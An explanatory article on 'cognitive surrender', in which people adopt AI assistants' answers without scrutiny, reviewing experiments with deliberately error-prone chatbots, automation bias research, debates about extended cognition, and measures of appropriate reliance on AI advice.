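# Cognitive surrender to AI tools: how relying on a machine can erode human reasoning, and how to design work so that people still think

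## What cognitive surrender is

Cognitive surrender is adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. The phrase has older theological roots, as the software engineer Addy Osmani notes in *Cognitive Surrender* (2026). Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave it its present meaning in January 2026 in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Cognitive surrender matters to anyone who uses a chatbot for work that calls for judgement, and to anyone who signs off such work, because an unexamined answer can look the same as a considered one.

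Suppose a notebook and a pen cost $22 together, and the notebook costs $20 more than the pen. A woman asks an AI assistant how much the pen costs. It answers $2, explaining that $22 minus $20 leaves $2. She enters $2 without checking it, though a check would have taken only a few seconds. The pen actually costs $1. If it cost $2, the notebook would cost $22 and the total would be $24.

Puzzles of this kind make up the Cognitive Reflection Test, a standard tool in psychology. Each has a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately and a right answer that can be found with simple arithmetic. Shaw and Nave gave people seven of these puzzles and a chatbot that they had secretly set to get some of them wrong. Most people who consulted the chatbot adopted its errors. AI assistants have also made such mistakes without being rigged. *Augment* (2025), published by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT),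 a British research consultancy, gives an example based on an old riddle. In the original, a surgeon refuses to operate on an injured boy, and the solution is that the surgeon is his mother. BIT changed the story so that the surgeon is happy to operate, which leaves nothing to solve. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. Those models are now more than a year old. Newer ones make fewer such mistakes, which also gives users less reason to check for them.

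Shaw and Nave define surrender more formally as a "tendency to defer judgment, effort, and responsibility" to an AI system's output, especially when that output is fluent, confident or easy to get. The definition applies whether or not the output is correct. If the assistant had returned $1, the woman would have surrendered just as completely, and nobody would have noticed. Overreliance is a narrower idea because it means accepting AI output that is wrong. Shaw and Nave also say that surrender is not irrational in itself, since deferring to a statistically better system may be a person's best option.

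### The same puzzle, offloaded

Suppose instead that the woman sees that twice the price of the pen, plus $20, makes $22. She uses a calculator to work out (22 − 20) ÷ 2, gets 1, and checks that answer against the puzzle. This is cognitive offloading, which means handing a defined part of a task to a tool while still directing and judging the whole. Nave draws the contrast in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), describing the calculator as taking over one piece of mathematics "while human reasoning stays in charge." Using the chatbot for the same calculation would also have been offloading, because she would still have set up the problem and judged the result herself.

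The older literature, including the best-known review, by Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert (2016), uses "cognitive offloading" broadly. *Before You Think* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the use of physical action to reduce the mental effort a task requires. Writing a shopping list fits that definition. Typing an entire puzzle into a chatbot arguably does too, which would make surrender an extreme form of offloading rather than its opposite. Shaw and Nave restrict the term to the deliberate delegation of a discrete task. Their narrower definition is more useful for telling offloading from surrender in practice, but the term may have different meanings in different studies.

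People can also slide from delegation into surrender, as Shaw describes in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026). Someone delegates a piece of programming to an assistant, sees that it works, and comes to trust the assistant. The trust then spreads to other questions, such as those about mental health, where the error rate may be quite different and the user doesn't know it. At every step the person still feels that they are delegating. This is plausible but remains a conjecture, because Shaw and Nave's experiments each observed people in a single sitting, and a slide of this kind would take weeks or months to appear.

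### Automation bias

Psychologists were studying a close relative of surrender long before chatbots. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote about automation bias in 1996, drawing on work with pilots and cockpit computers. It is the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. Mosier and colleagues later traced both errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing," in a definition that Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) quote in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*

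Suppose the woman in the notebook puzzle works out the answer herself on a form with an automatic checker. She writes $1, the checker wrongly marks it as an error, and she changes it to $2 even though her own working is in front of her. Researchers call this an error of commission. Or she writes $2, no warning appears, and she takes the lack of a warning as proof that she was right. This is an error of omission, which has no clear counterpart in cognitive surrender, where there is always an AI answer to adopt.

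Both errors appeared in a laboratory study that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulated aircraft, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. Skitka's team told this half that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right. On six of 100 events the aid gave no alert, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six others the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. Yet the aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. An aid can improve average performance while creating a new kind of mistake, so a rise in average accuracy doesn't show whether people are still checking.

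Cognitive surrender partly overlaps with automation bias. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, automation bias requires evidence against the aid that the person could have consulted. A pilot who follows a bad instruction when no cockpit reading contradicts it has made an error, but not a biased one. Surrender doesn't require contrary evidence, and it includes cases where the AI is right. The two overlap in what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence. In the strong form, people look at it but follow the machine anyway, which is harder to classify as surrender because they have done some thinking. This difference affects the choice of remedy, since people who never looked may only need a reason to look, while those who looked and still followed the machine have misplaced their trust.

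### Two systems of thinking, and a third

Shaw and Nave build their account on the theory of two types of thinking that Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). System 1 is fast, intuitive and nearly effortless. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people tend to avoid it when they can. On the Capitol Forum call, Nave illustrated System 1 with 2 + 2 and System 2 with 1,347 × 12, which most people can work out, though many would want a reason to do so.

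On this account, System 1 produces a first answer by default. System 2 engages when a person senses conflict or uncertainty, or when enough is at stake. The $2 answer to the notebook puzzle comes from System 1, and someone who finds it suspiciously easy will check it and arrive at $1. People differ in how readily they check their first answer. "Need for cognition" is psychologists' term for how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. Not everyone accepts that the mind divides so neatly, and Shaw and Nave themselves call the distinction simplistic, but it explains a wide range of results.

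They object that the theory assumes all thinking happens inside the head. Their extension, Tri-System Theory, adds a System 3, or artificial cognition. System 3 is external, meaning that it runs on computers and its user cannot inspect it by introspection. It is also automated, and it is data-driven, so it inherits the gaps and biases of its training data. It is dynamic because, unlike an encyclopedia, it responds to the user in real time.

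According to Nave, System 3 is potent because it combines features of the other two. Its output looks analytical, like System 2's, but getting it takes hardly more effort than using System 1. Doubt ordinarily prompts a person to deliberate, but a confident answer with a reason attached can remove the doubt before they start. Shaw and Nave infer this mechanism from people's answers and their raised confidence; they did not observe it directly.

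They list six routes that an answer can take through the three systems. Here each route is applied to the notebook puzzle.

| Route | Path from question to answer | What the woman does |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 | Writes $2 because it comes to mind |
| Deliberation | System 1, then doubt, then System 2 | Distrusts $2, works it out, writes $1 |
| Cognitive offloading | System 1 or 2, then System 3 as a helper, then System 1 or 2 | Sets up the sum, has a tool calculate it, tests the result |
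| Cognitive surrender | A brief System 1 reaction, then System 3, sometimes System 1 again | Reads the puzzle, asks the assistant, finds $2 plausible, submits it |
| Autopilot | System 3 alone | Pastes in the puzzle unread and pastes out the reply |
| Mixed routes | Several passes among the three | Gets $2 from the assistant, checks it and overrides it |

An override means giving an answer different from the AI's. The mixed routes also include checking the AI's answer and then adopting it, which looks the same as surrender in the results if the answer was right. Autopilot and surrender differ only in whether the person glances at the question. Both involve little or no scrutiny, so they can share a name for practical purposes.

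### Is this only trust in an expert?

Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues argue that cognitive surrender is what philosophers call epistemic deference, and that no new system of the mind is needed to explain it. People have always accepted answers from others without checking them, as most patients do with a diagnosis they could not have reached themselves. Shaw and Nave's results, they write, would "in all likelihood" recur if a confident human adviser gave the same answers as the chatbot. If AI differs only in speed, scale or availability, they say, that is a difference of degree. They also argue that Shaw and Nave's theory contradicts itself, because people surrender to something outside themselves, so the AI they surrender to cannot be a third system of their own mind.

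Asked on the Capitol Forum call whether a human could do the same job as System 3, Nave replied that System 3 is easy to use, available around the clock and never tired, and that no human is like that. Shaw added that a doctor or lawyer is an expert in one field, while a chatbot will take questions on anything. Wharton Executive Education adds that human advice usually carries signs of uncertainty, which prompt the listener to weigh it, while AI output carries few. Fluent text may even make people less inclined to weigh the advice. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, propose that coherent, responsive language leads people to perceive an understanding mind behind it, even when they know they are using a program.

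Most of this reply concedes that the difference is one of degree. The argument about missing signs of doubt is stronger, but confident doctors exist too, and there is little evidence to settle the matter. Shaw and Nave compared people who had a chatbot with people who had none, and did not include a human adviser. In medicine, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent generative models worsen automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. The critics predict that a human adviser would have just as strong an effect. This fits poorly with experiments they cite elsewhere in the same paper, by Glickman and Sharot (2025), in which biased AI systems amplified people's biases more than other humans did.

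Shaw and Nave already place System 3 outside the brain, so much of the dispute over self-contradiction is about the word "system". Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues prefer to speak of a System 0, which filters and arranges information before a person starts thinking. Their example is the AI summary above a page of search results. Whichever term is used, they are right that someone can adopt an AI's answer without having decided to consult an AI.

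A team leader who wants to know whether colleagues really read what they approve does not need to settle how the mind is structured, but how often people defer does matter. A patient may defer to a doctor a few times a year, while a chatbot user can defer on every question of a working day. If deferring has any lasting effect on habits or skills, it would come from that frequency.

### Three harms and two kinds of protection

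People worry about three possible harms from cognitive surrender. People may accept wrong answers now. Learners may never acquire a skill because the AI does the work for them. Experienced people may lose a skill through lack of practice, which is called deskilling. Shaw distinguished between the last two on the Capitol Forum call and considered students' failure to acquire skills the much larger issue for the future.

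Each harm needs its own evidence. Planting errors in an assistant's answers will show whether people accept them, but to measure skill, researchers have to test unaided performance, meaning how well people do the task without the AI. For learners, they must compare people who studied with an AI to people who didn't. For experienced workers, they need to know how skilled the workers were before they used one. Better AI also affects the harms differently, because a more accurate assistant gives people fewer wrong answers to accept but even fewer chances to practise. Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because operators must take over when the machine fails but are out of practice from letting it do the work.

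In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw asks whether the remedy for cognitive surrender lies with users, through training and AI literacy, or with designers, through prompts and roadblocks. A closely related distinction is between self-restraint and structural protection. Self-restraint protects users only if they choose to keep to it each time, as with a resolution to attempt every problem before opening the chatbot. Structural protection is a feature of the tool, workflow or organisation that works whether or not the user feels like thinking at that moment, such as a form that hides the AI's answer until the user has entered their own. A warning that the user can dismiss with a click counts as self-restraint, even though a designer put it there.

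Neither kind of protection requires people to give up AI. One model for using AI while still thinking is the centaur, a team of human and machine in which the human directs and each does what it does better. Nave similarly recommends using AI as a "partner of thought where the locus of control is still yours," though he grants that this takes more effort than surrendering.

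## Testing whether people accept wrong answers

When an AI is right, researchers can't tell from a person's answer whether the person checked it, so tests for cognitive surrender use planted errors. Researchers give participants an AI assistant and choose at random which questions it will get wrong, without telling the participants. A second group answers the same questions without AI.

The second group matters because people also make mistakes by themselves. According to Wharton Executive Education, Nave says a good AI system helps its users when it is right and does them no harm when it is wrong. Testing a system against that standard requires comparing the two groups. People who check properly should do at least as well with a wrong assistant as they would with none.

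People also need to be free to ignore the assistant. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw warns other researchers that an answer printed in a hypothetical scenario is a poor substitute for a working chatbot that people can open or ignore. He recommends controlling only the assistant's answers to the question under study and leaving the rest of its behaviour alone.

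### Seven puzzles and a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments of this kind, with 1,372 people in all. They used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, reworded so that people who knew the originals would be less likely to recognise them. In one of the originals, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and takes 48 days to cover a lake. How long does it take to cover half the lake? The answer that comes to mind is 24 days, but the right answer is 47, because the patch doubles once more on the last day.

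Shaw and Nave built a chatbot, GPT-4o, into the survey page. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short explanation. For the lily pad problem, a wrong reply would be 24 days, perhaps explained by saying that half the lake takes half the time. The chatbot behaved normally on any other subject. People could ask it as much as they liked, or nothing at all, and they typed in their own final answers.

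In Study 1, Shaw and Nave tested 359 people in a university laboratory. They gave 238 of them the chatbot and had the other 121 work alone. Those with the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The difference between these two rates, called discrimination, was only about 13 percentage points.

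People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With the chatbot, they solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They scored about 14 percentage points lower with wrong answers than without the chatbot, so they failed Nave's standard.

The 79.8% may overstate the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the planted wrong answer anyway. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already thought of 24 days before the chatbot gave that answer would count as following it, even though it hadn't changed their answer. The 14-point fall avoids this problem because it counts only right answers lost. But it understates the effect on people who asked the chatbot, because it also includes the puzzles on which people didn't open it.

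Shaw and Nave pooled all the cases from their three studies in which someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. People adopted the error in 73.2% of these cases, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. In 19.7% they overrode it and got the puzzle right, which counts as offloading, and in the remaining 7.1% they overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong. These labels depend only on the answer, so someone who read the explanation closely and found it convincing counts as surrendering, just like someone who copied the number in two seconds. The 73.2% is best read as the rate at which people accepted wrong answers, and the rate at which they did so without thinking must be lower.

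### A 30-second limit

Study 2 tested whether time pressure makes people defer more to the chatbot. It had 485 participants, most of them online and the rest in a laboratory. They all had access to the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which was placed at random and served as the comparison. About half had 30 seconds per puzzle, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles but no more likely to open the chatbot. Without AI, accuracy was 46.9% with unlimited time and 32.6% with the limit. People opened the chatbot on 53.9% of puzzles with unlimited time and 49.9% with the limit, and they followed its wrong answers 74.6% and 72.3% of the time, respectively. The pooled analysis does suggest that time pressure made surrender more likely relative to a successful override, but the estimate is very imprecise, with the odds rising by anywhere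 from 3% to almost tenfold.

The time limit also didn't change how much accuracy depended on the chatbot being right. Hurried or not, people who opened it at least twice scored just under 60 percentage points higher on puzzles where it was right than on puzzles where it was wrong. Hurried people who used the chatbot solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. People with unlimited time solved 46.9% without it, so a correct chatbot more than made up for the lost time. However, the people who used the chatbot had chosen to, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

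### Pay and feedback

In Study 3, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. They recruited 450 people online and gave about half of them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also told this group immediately after each puzzle whether their answer was right. The rest received no bonus or feedback.

Pay and feedback together raised the rate at which people overrode wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed right answers slightly more often, 92.2% of the time compared with 87.6%, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. The gap between how often they followed right answers and how often they followed wrong ones grew from about 8 points to about 35. This is the clearest evidence in the three studies that deference can change with circumstances.

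| Group | Solved without AI | Solved when AI was right | Solved when AI was wrong | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, unlimited time | 46.9% | 80.0%* | 20.4%* | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3%* | 12.1%* | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
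| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 92.2% | 57.7% |

*Only people who opened the chatbot at least twice. The last two columns cover only puzzles on which people consulted it.

Even so, people with pay and feedback accepted well over half of the wrong answers they saw. They solved 81.0% of puzzles when the chatbot was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, a gap of about 36 points, compared with 38 for people without pay or feedback. They solved 64.2% of puzzles without AI, so a wrong chatbot lowered their score by about 19 points, more than it lowered the other group's. Much of their improvement seems to have come from working harder on every puzzle. However, the figures without AI come from a single puzzle per person, so a small difference between the two groups' drops means little.

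Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together in Study 3, so the study cannot show which of them made the difference. This matters for designing work because an employer can pay for accuracy as long as errors are eventually found, but can rarely tell people within seconds whether they were right.

### Who surrendered most

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor. In Study 1, people who trusted AI more opened the chatbot more often, and each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Trust also predicted following wrong answers in Study 2. But people filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported high trust because they had just relied on a chatbot that seemed to work.

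The evidence on ability and temperament is less settled. Fluid intelligence, or skill at solving unfamiliar problems, strongly predicted resistance to wrong answers in Study 1, but in Study 2 it predicted neither who used the chatbot nor who followed it. In Study 1, people high in need for cognition used the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong, but once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its errors. Study 2 found no reliable link between need for cognition and either using the chatbot or following it.

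The measure may explain part of the inconsistency. The Study 2 analysis combined right and wrong advice, and a sharp reasoner should follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong, so the two effects could cancel out. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three studies, both traits were associated with smaller losses from wrong answers. The safest reading is that enjoying hard thinking gives some protection. These results don't justify exempting clever colleagues from checks, because the protection was partial even where it appeared.

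### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but sometimes the best response is to give no answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who could always decline to answer. The six questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*.

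The researchers chose these questions because AI would get them wrong. Such details seldom appear in online text, so a language model trained mostly on text tends to invent them. The model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, failed almost every time. Good advice would have given people a sound reason to stop saying "I don't know", but because the advice was bad, answering more questions mostly meant making more mistakes. Participants couldn't have known this, though, so their errors alone don't show that consulting the AI was unreasonable.

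In the first experiment, people could ask the live model each question. They declined to answer 36% of questions without AI and 6% with it. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with stored replies from the first one. This time, people declined to answer 44% of questions without AI and 3% with it.

In the other three experiments, people in the "stakes" groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside the question, much as AI summaries now appear above search results.

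| Experiment | How the AI's answer arrived | Share declined, no stakes: without AI / with AI | Share declined, with stakes: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Live, on request | 0.36 / 0.06 | – |
| 1b | Stored, on request | 0.44 / 0.03 | – |
| 2 | Stored, on request | 0.17 / 0.01 | 0.21 / 0.02 |
| 3 | Stored, on request, with reminders of the stakes | 0.32 / 0.02 | 0.41 / 0.08 |
| 4 | Stored, shown automatically | 0.35 / 0.01 | 0.39 / 0.07 |

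Financial stakes helped only a little. In Experiment 3, where a reminder of the payment rule accompanied every question, people with stakes asked for the AI's answer on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for people without stakes, and got 16% of answers right rather than 11%. People with stakes but no AI got 27% right. Under the payment rule, the average loss over six questions works out to about 36 cents with AI and about 3 cents without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that stakes would have less effect on people's willingness to decline to answer when they had AI, but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Money made people slightly more willing to decline whether or not they had AI.

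People with AI also got fewer questions right than people without it, although they answered more. When nothing was at stake, correct answers fell from an average of 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it across the last three experiments. Some people must therefore have given up answers they knew or could have guessed.

Two of the stored replies contained answers that the answer key accepts. One of the three replies about the turtle in the animated film *Momo* called it green, and one about the football uniform began with white. Someone who copied every reply would have scored between about 6% and 11%, depending on how the scorers treated the uniform reply. Without stakes, the groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%, so they seem to have added hardly anything of their own.

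### Borrowed confidence

In Experiment 2, Marcoccia and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. Without AI or payment for accuracy, people's average confidence was 29.6 and they got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI, average confidence was 75.9, but people got 10% right. Paying for accuracy barely changed the confidence of people who had the AI.

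Shaw and Nave found a smaller effect in the same direction. In Study 1, average confidence rose 11.7 points, from 65.3% without the chatbot to 77.0% with it. Accuracy, averaged over right and wrong chatbot answers, rose by only about 5 points. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not noticeably less confident. The effect was probably larger in the film experiments because people knew so little about the questions beforehand.

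This can be called borrowed confidence, because it comes from having an answer rather than from knowing that the answer is right. Marcoccia and colleagues compare it to earlier findings that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things. They suspect AI makes the problem worse, because a search may return conflicting sources, while a chatbot typically gives a single decisive answer.

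In Study 3, Shaw and Nave asked people how confident they were after every puzzle. Each additional 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right, but people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. A manager who asks a colleague "Are you sure?" will therefore learn little about whether the colleague checked the chatbot's answer, and it would be more useful to ask how they know.

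### An assistant with a track record

The nearest thing to an independent test is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026). People answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each and answered them again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. It was instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, which made it harder to resist than Shaw and Nave's chatbot, and people could not choose to avoid using it.

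In the first four conversations, the adviser argued only for right answers, only for wrong ones, or for an equal mix of the two. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's original answer. Jones and colleagues used this to test whether people had by then learned how far to trust it.

Without feedback, an adviser's past accuracy made almost no difference to how often it persuaded people. On questions people were unsure about, an adviser that had been right four times persuaded them 90% of the time, and one that had been wrong four times did so 89% of the time. When people had learned the right answer after each conversation, the figures were 95% and 61%. Trust was high from the first conversation and mainly fell when people saw errors, rather than starting low and growing with good experience.

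In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues based the last conversation on the question that each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser then argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also assigned feedback at random, which showed that feedback alone can change how much people defer, a point that Shaw and Nave's Study 3 had left open.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Gave up their right answer, with feedback | Gave up their right answer, without feedback |
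|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference between the two figures without feedback is small enough to be chance. The top row is more worrying. After feedback had confirmed four times in a row that the adviser was right, people followed its wrong advice over something they knew in two out of three cases. Feedback had taught them that the adviser was usually right, which made them more vulnerable the one time it was wrong.

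Jones and colleagues also compare AI advice with human advice, which had been missing from the dispute over whether surrender is merely ordinary trust in an expert. In their fourth experiment, some people received advice from another participant instead of from GPT-5, without being told which they had. GPT-5 persuaded people in 83% of all conversations, and the human advisers did so in 65%. On the first question where participant and adviser disagreed, before the adviser had a track record, the figures were 83% and 50%. This counts against the prediction that a human adviser would have just as strong an effect. But the human advisers were members of the public, they often had to defend an answer they had rejected, and their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. A fair comparison would need human advisers who are experts, such as physicists.

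Some people who accepted a wrong answer in these experiments were still thinking. Across all four, people asked probing questions in half of the conversations and openly disagreed in almost a third. In the third experiment, some people received only a one-line hint that named the supposed answer without arguing for it. Just 17% of them adopted it on the final question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Many people, then, were persuaded by an argument, which is a different failing from copying an answer unread. Freire and colleagues note that Shaw and Nave did not test whether a chatbot's human-like manner causes surrender. The hint comparison doesn't settle this either, because a conversation adds both a manner and an argument.

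### How far the results reach

The strongest argument against alarm is that ordinary assistants are wrong far less often than the ones in these experiments. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the film model was wrong almost every time, on questions chosen to produce errors. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three got Monica's vehicle wrong (it was a Toyota Aygo) but were often right on the rest. Even Shaw and Nave's rigged chatbot raised average accuracy from about 46% to 51%. On this view, the experiments created a harm that people would rarely encounter in real use.

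This is a good argument against reading the 14-point loss as a forecast, but a weaker one against the finding that people miss errors, because that finding concerns what happens once an error has occurred. Rarer errors may also be harder to catch. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an assistant that is usually right. Jones and colleagues came close with an adviser that was right four times and then wrong. When people had feedback, this adviser was the most persuasive of those tested. But four questions make a short record, and nobody in these experiments had used an assistant for months and learned where it tends to fail.

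Online samples are a lesser concern than low stakes. People who take surveys for small payments have reason to hurry, but participants in Study 1, who sat in laboratory cubicles, overrode 20.2% of wrong answers, and the unpaid group in Study 3, which was entirely online, overrode 20.0%. Ten or twenty cents matters much less to people than a patient's health or a professional reputation. Since even these sums changed behaviour somewhat, larger ones might change it more, but none of the three teams tested that.

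The puzzles also differ from most work because they are short and have a single right answer, and Shaw and Nave's are designed to mislead intuition. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that knowing the subject offers some protection. When people were 50% confident in their original answer, the AI was about as persuasive for false answers as for true ones. At 90% confidence, it was about 17 points more persuasive when arguing for the truth. An accountant may therefore catch more errors in an AI's summary of accounts she knows well than these experiments imply, but may not do so when she asks it about employment law.

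Evidence from more ordinary tasks is only beginning to appear. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes a study in which 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with an AI that supplied plausible misinformation. The researchers examined both people's answers and logs of what they did. The people who relied most on the AI often pasted in whole paragraphs without first trying to understand the task, and they sometimes accepted misinformation after visibly hesitating over it. Those who relied on it least read the task carefully and went through the material more closely. Shaw told Dolan that his experiments were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild," and that field studies in medicine, law and education should come next.

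## Judging when it is reasonable to defer

People rely every day on sources they cannot check, and usually they are right to. A patient takes prescribed tablets without reading the clinical trials, a driver follows a map through an unfamiliar town, and hardly anyone redoes a calculator's long division. Nobody has time to check everything, and checking can make the result worse if the checker is less reliable than the source.

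Suppose an AI assistant gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a man who would get 70 right by himself can't tell which of its answers are wrong. If he copies them all, he gets 90. If he instead gives his own answers to 20 questions picked at random, he replaces about 18 right answers with about 14, and his score drops to about 86. Overriding the assistant improves his score only if he can pick out questions on which it is more likely to be wrong than he is.

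Shaw and Nave call surrender "not inherently irrational" and say it may make sense for risk assessment and problems with extensive data. They worry that people "may not know when or why they have deferred." Copying was sensible for the man in the example because his score was lower than the assistant's, but most people who ask a chatbot something know neither their own score nor the chatbot's.

Patients can trust doctors without checking each prescription because other people have checked the doctors' exams, licences and records of how earlier patients fared. People using a bad map soon notice when the road isn't there, and a calculator does one narrow job almost perfectly. Pillay (2026) observes in TIME that earlier tools took over separate mental processes, such as memory or computation, while people now use AI for wedding toasts and tax returns alike. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden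 Understanding* (2026) distinguishes appropriate delegation from deference "beyond a system's demonstrated capabilities". By that distinction, a chatbot's good record on tax returns is a reason to rely on it for tax returns, but not for other tasks.

### Tools as part of the mind

Some philosophers deny that relying on a tool means giving up any thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Their example, which *Enacting Media* recounts, is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps in a notebook what other people keep in memory. On this view, if the notebook is reliable and always to hand, and Otto trusts it, it does for him what memory does for others. Clark wrote in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". If they are right, asking whether a person or their AI assistant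 did the thinking is a little like asking whether Otto or his notebook remembered an address.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in *Extended Virtue Epistemology*, accepts part of this. He argues that a process running partly outside the head can give a person knowledge, but that intellectual virtue can extend in the same way only up to a point. An April 2026 conference talk, *Extended Cognition and the AI Challenge to Higher Education*, applies the point to students. Once an assistant feels as natural to use as memory, students will have less reason to develop their own abilities, and they cannot hand over the character traits that make someone a good thinker.

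Pritchard's 2026 paper on the subject is titled *Why technology doesn't normally make you dumber, but agentic AI will*. "Agentic" refers to AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) credit him with the idea that in ordinary offloading a person keeps the "executive cognitive process", roughly the job of deciding what to do and how the parts fit together. He argues that generative AI makes possible something different in kind.

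This is a better dividing line than the skull. Otto decides what goes into his notebook and what to do with it, whereas someone who pastes in a whole problem and copies out the reply has decided almost nothing. But the line only separates people who are still thinking from people who aren't, and doesn't settle when they ought to be. The patient with the tablets has no grip on the structure of the doctor's reasoning either, and is still right to take them. Whether to defer depends on how often the source is right, how often the person is, and whether the person can tell the difference.

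### Why agreement reveals so little

Researchers who study AI advice call the ideal *appropriate reliance*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on it and adopts an earlier definition, in which people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They can fail by following incorrect advice (overreliance) or by rejecting correct advice (underreliance). A measure called discrimination combines both errors into one number by subtracting how often a person follows incorrect advice from how often they follow correct advice.

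A manager who wants to know whether a team is thinking might check how often it agrees with the AI, since any system that logs edits can provide that figure. Suppose the AI gives 100 answers and 80 are right.

| What the person does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 0 points |
| Rejects 20 answers at random | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0 points |
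| Finds every error | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 100 points |

The second and third people have the same agreement rate, although one is guessing and the other is perfect. A high rate doesn't show whether someone is checking either. If the AI were right 99% of the time, a flawless checker would agree with it 99% of the time, almost as often as someone who accepted every answer unread. A target such as "override at least 5% of suggestions" would do harm here, because the team could meet it only by rejecting good answers.

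Discrimination does distinguish these people. In the rigged-chatbot experiments, it ranged from about 35 points for people with pay and feedback to about −5 for people with a 30-second limit, who followed slightly more of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The difference between the hurried and unhurried groups could be due to chance.

Even discrimination doesn't show whether a person agreed with the AI only because they had already reached the same answer. Raees and Papangelis describe a newer approach that records the person's own answer before showing the AI's. The informative cases are then those where only one of the two answers was right.

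| First answer | AI's answer | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Underreliance | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Right | Wrong | Correct reliance on oneself | Overreliance |

Each row gives a rate, and Jones and colleagues measured the one in the second row by having an adviser argue against answers that people had got right. But making people answer first also makes them think first, so this method doesn't measure how they ordinarily behave. The 22 experiments also provide little evidence about professionals, since 20 of them tested novices.

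All these measures require someone who knows which answers were right, and enough wrong answers to give a meaningful result. An assistant that errs 1% of the time will produce only about ten errors in 1,000 answers, so a team that wants to measure how well it tells right answers from wrong ones will probably have to plant some errors.

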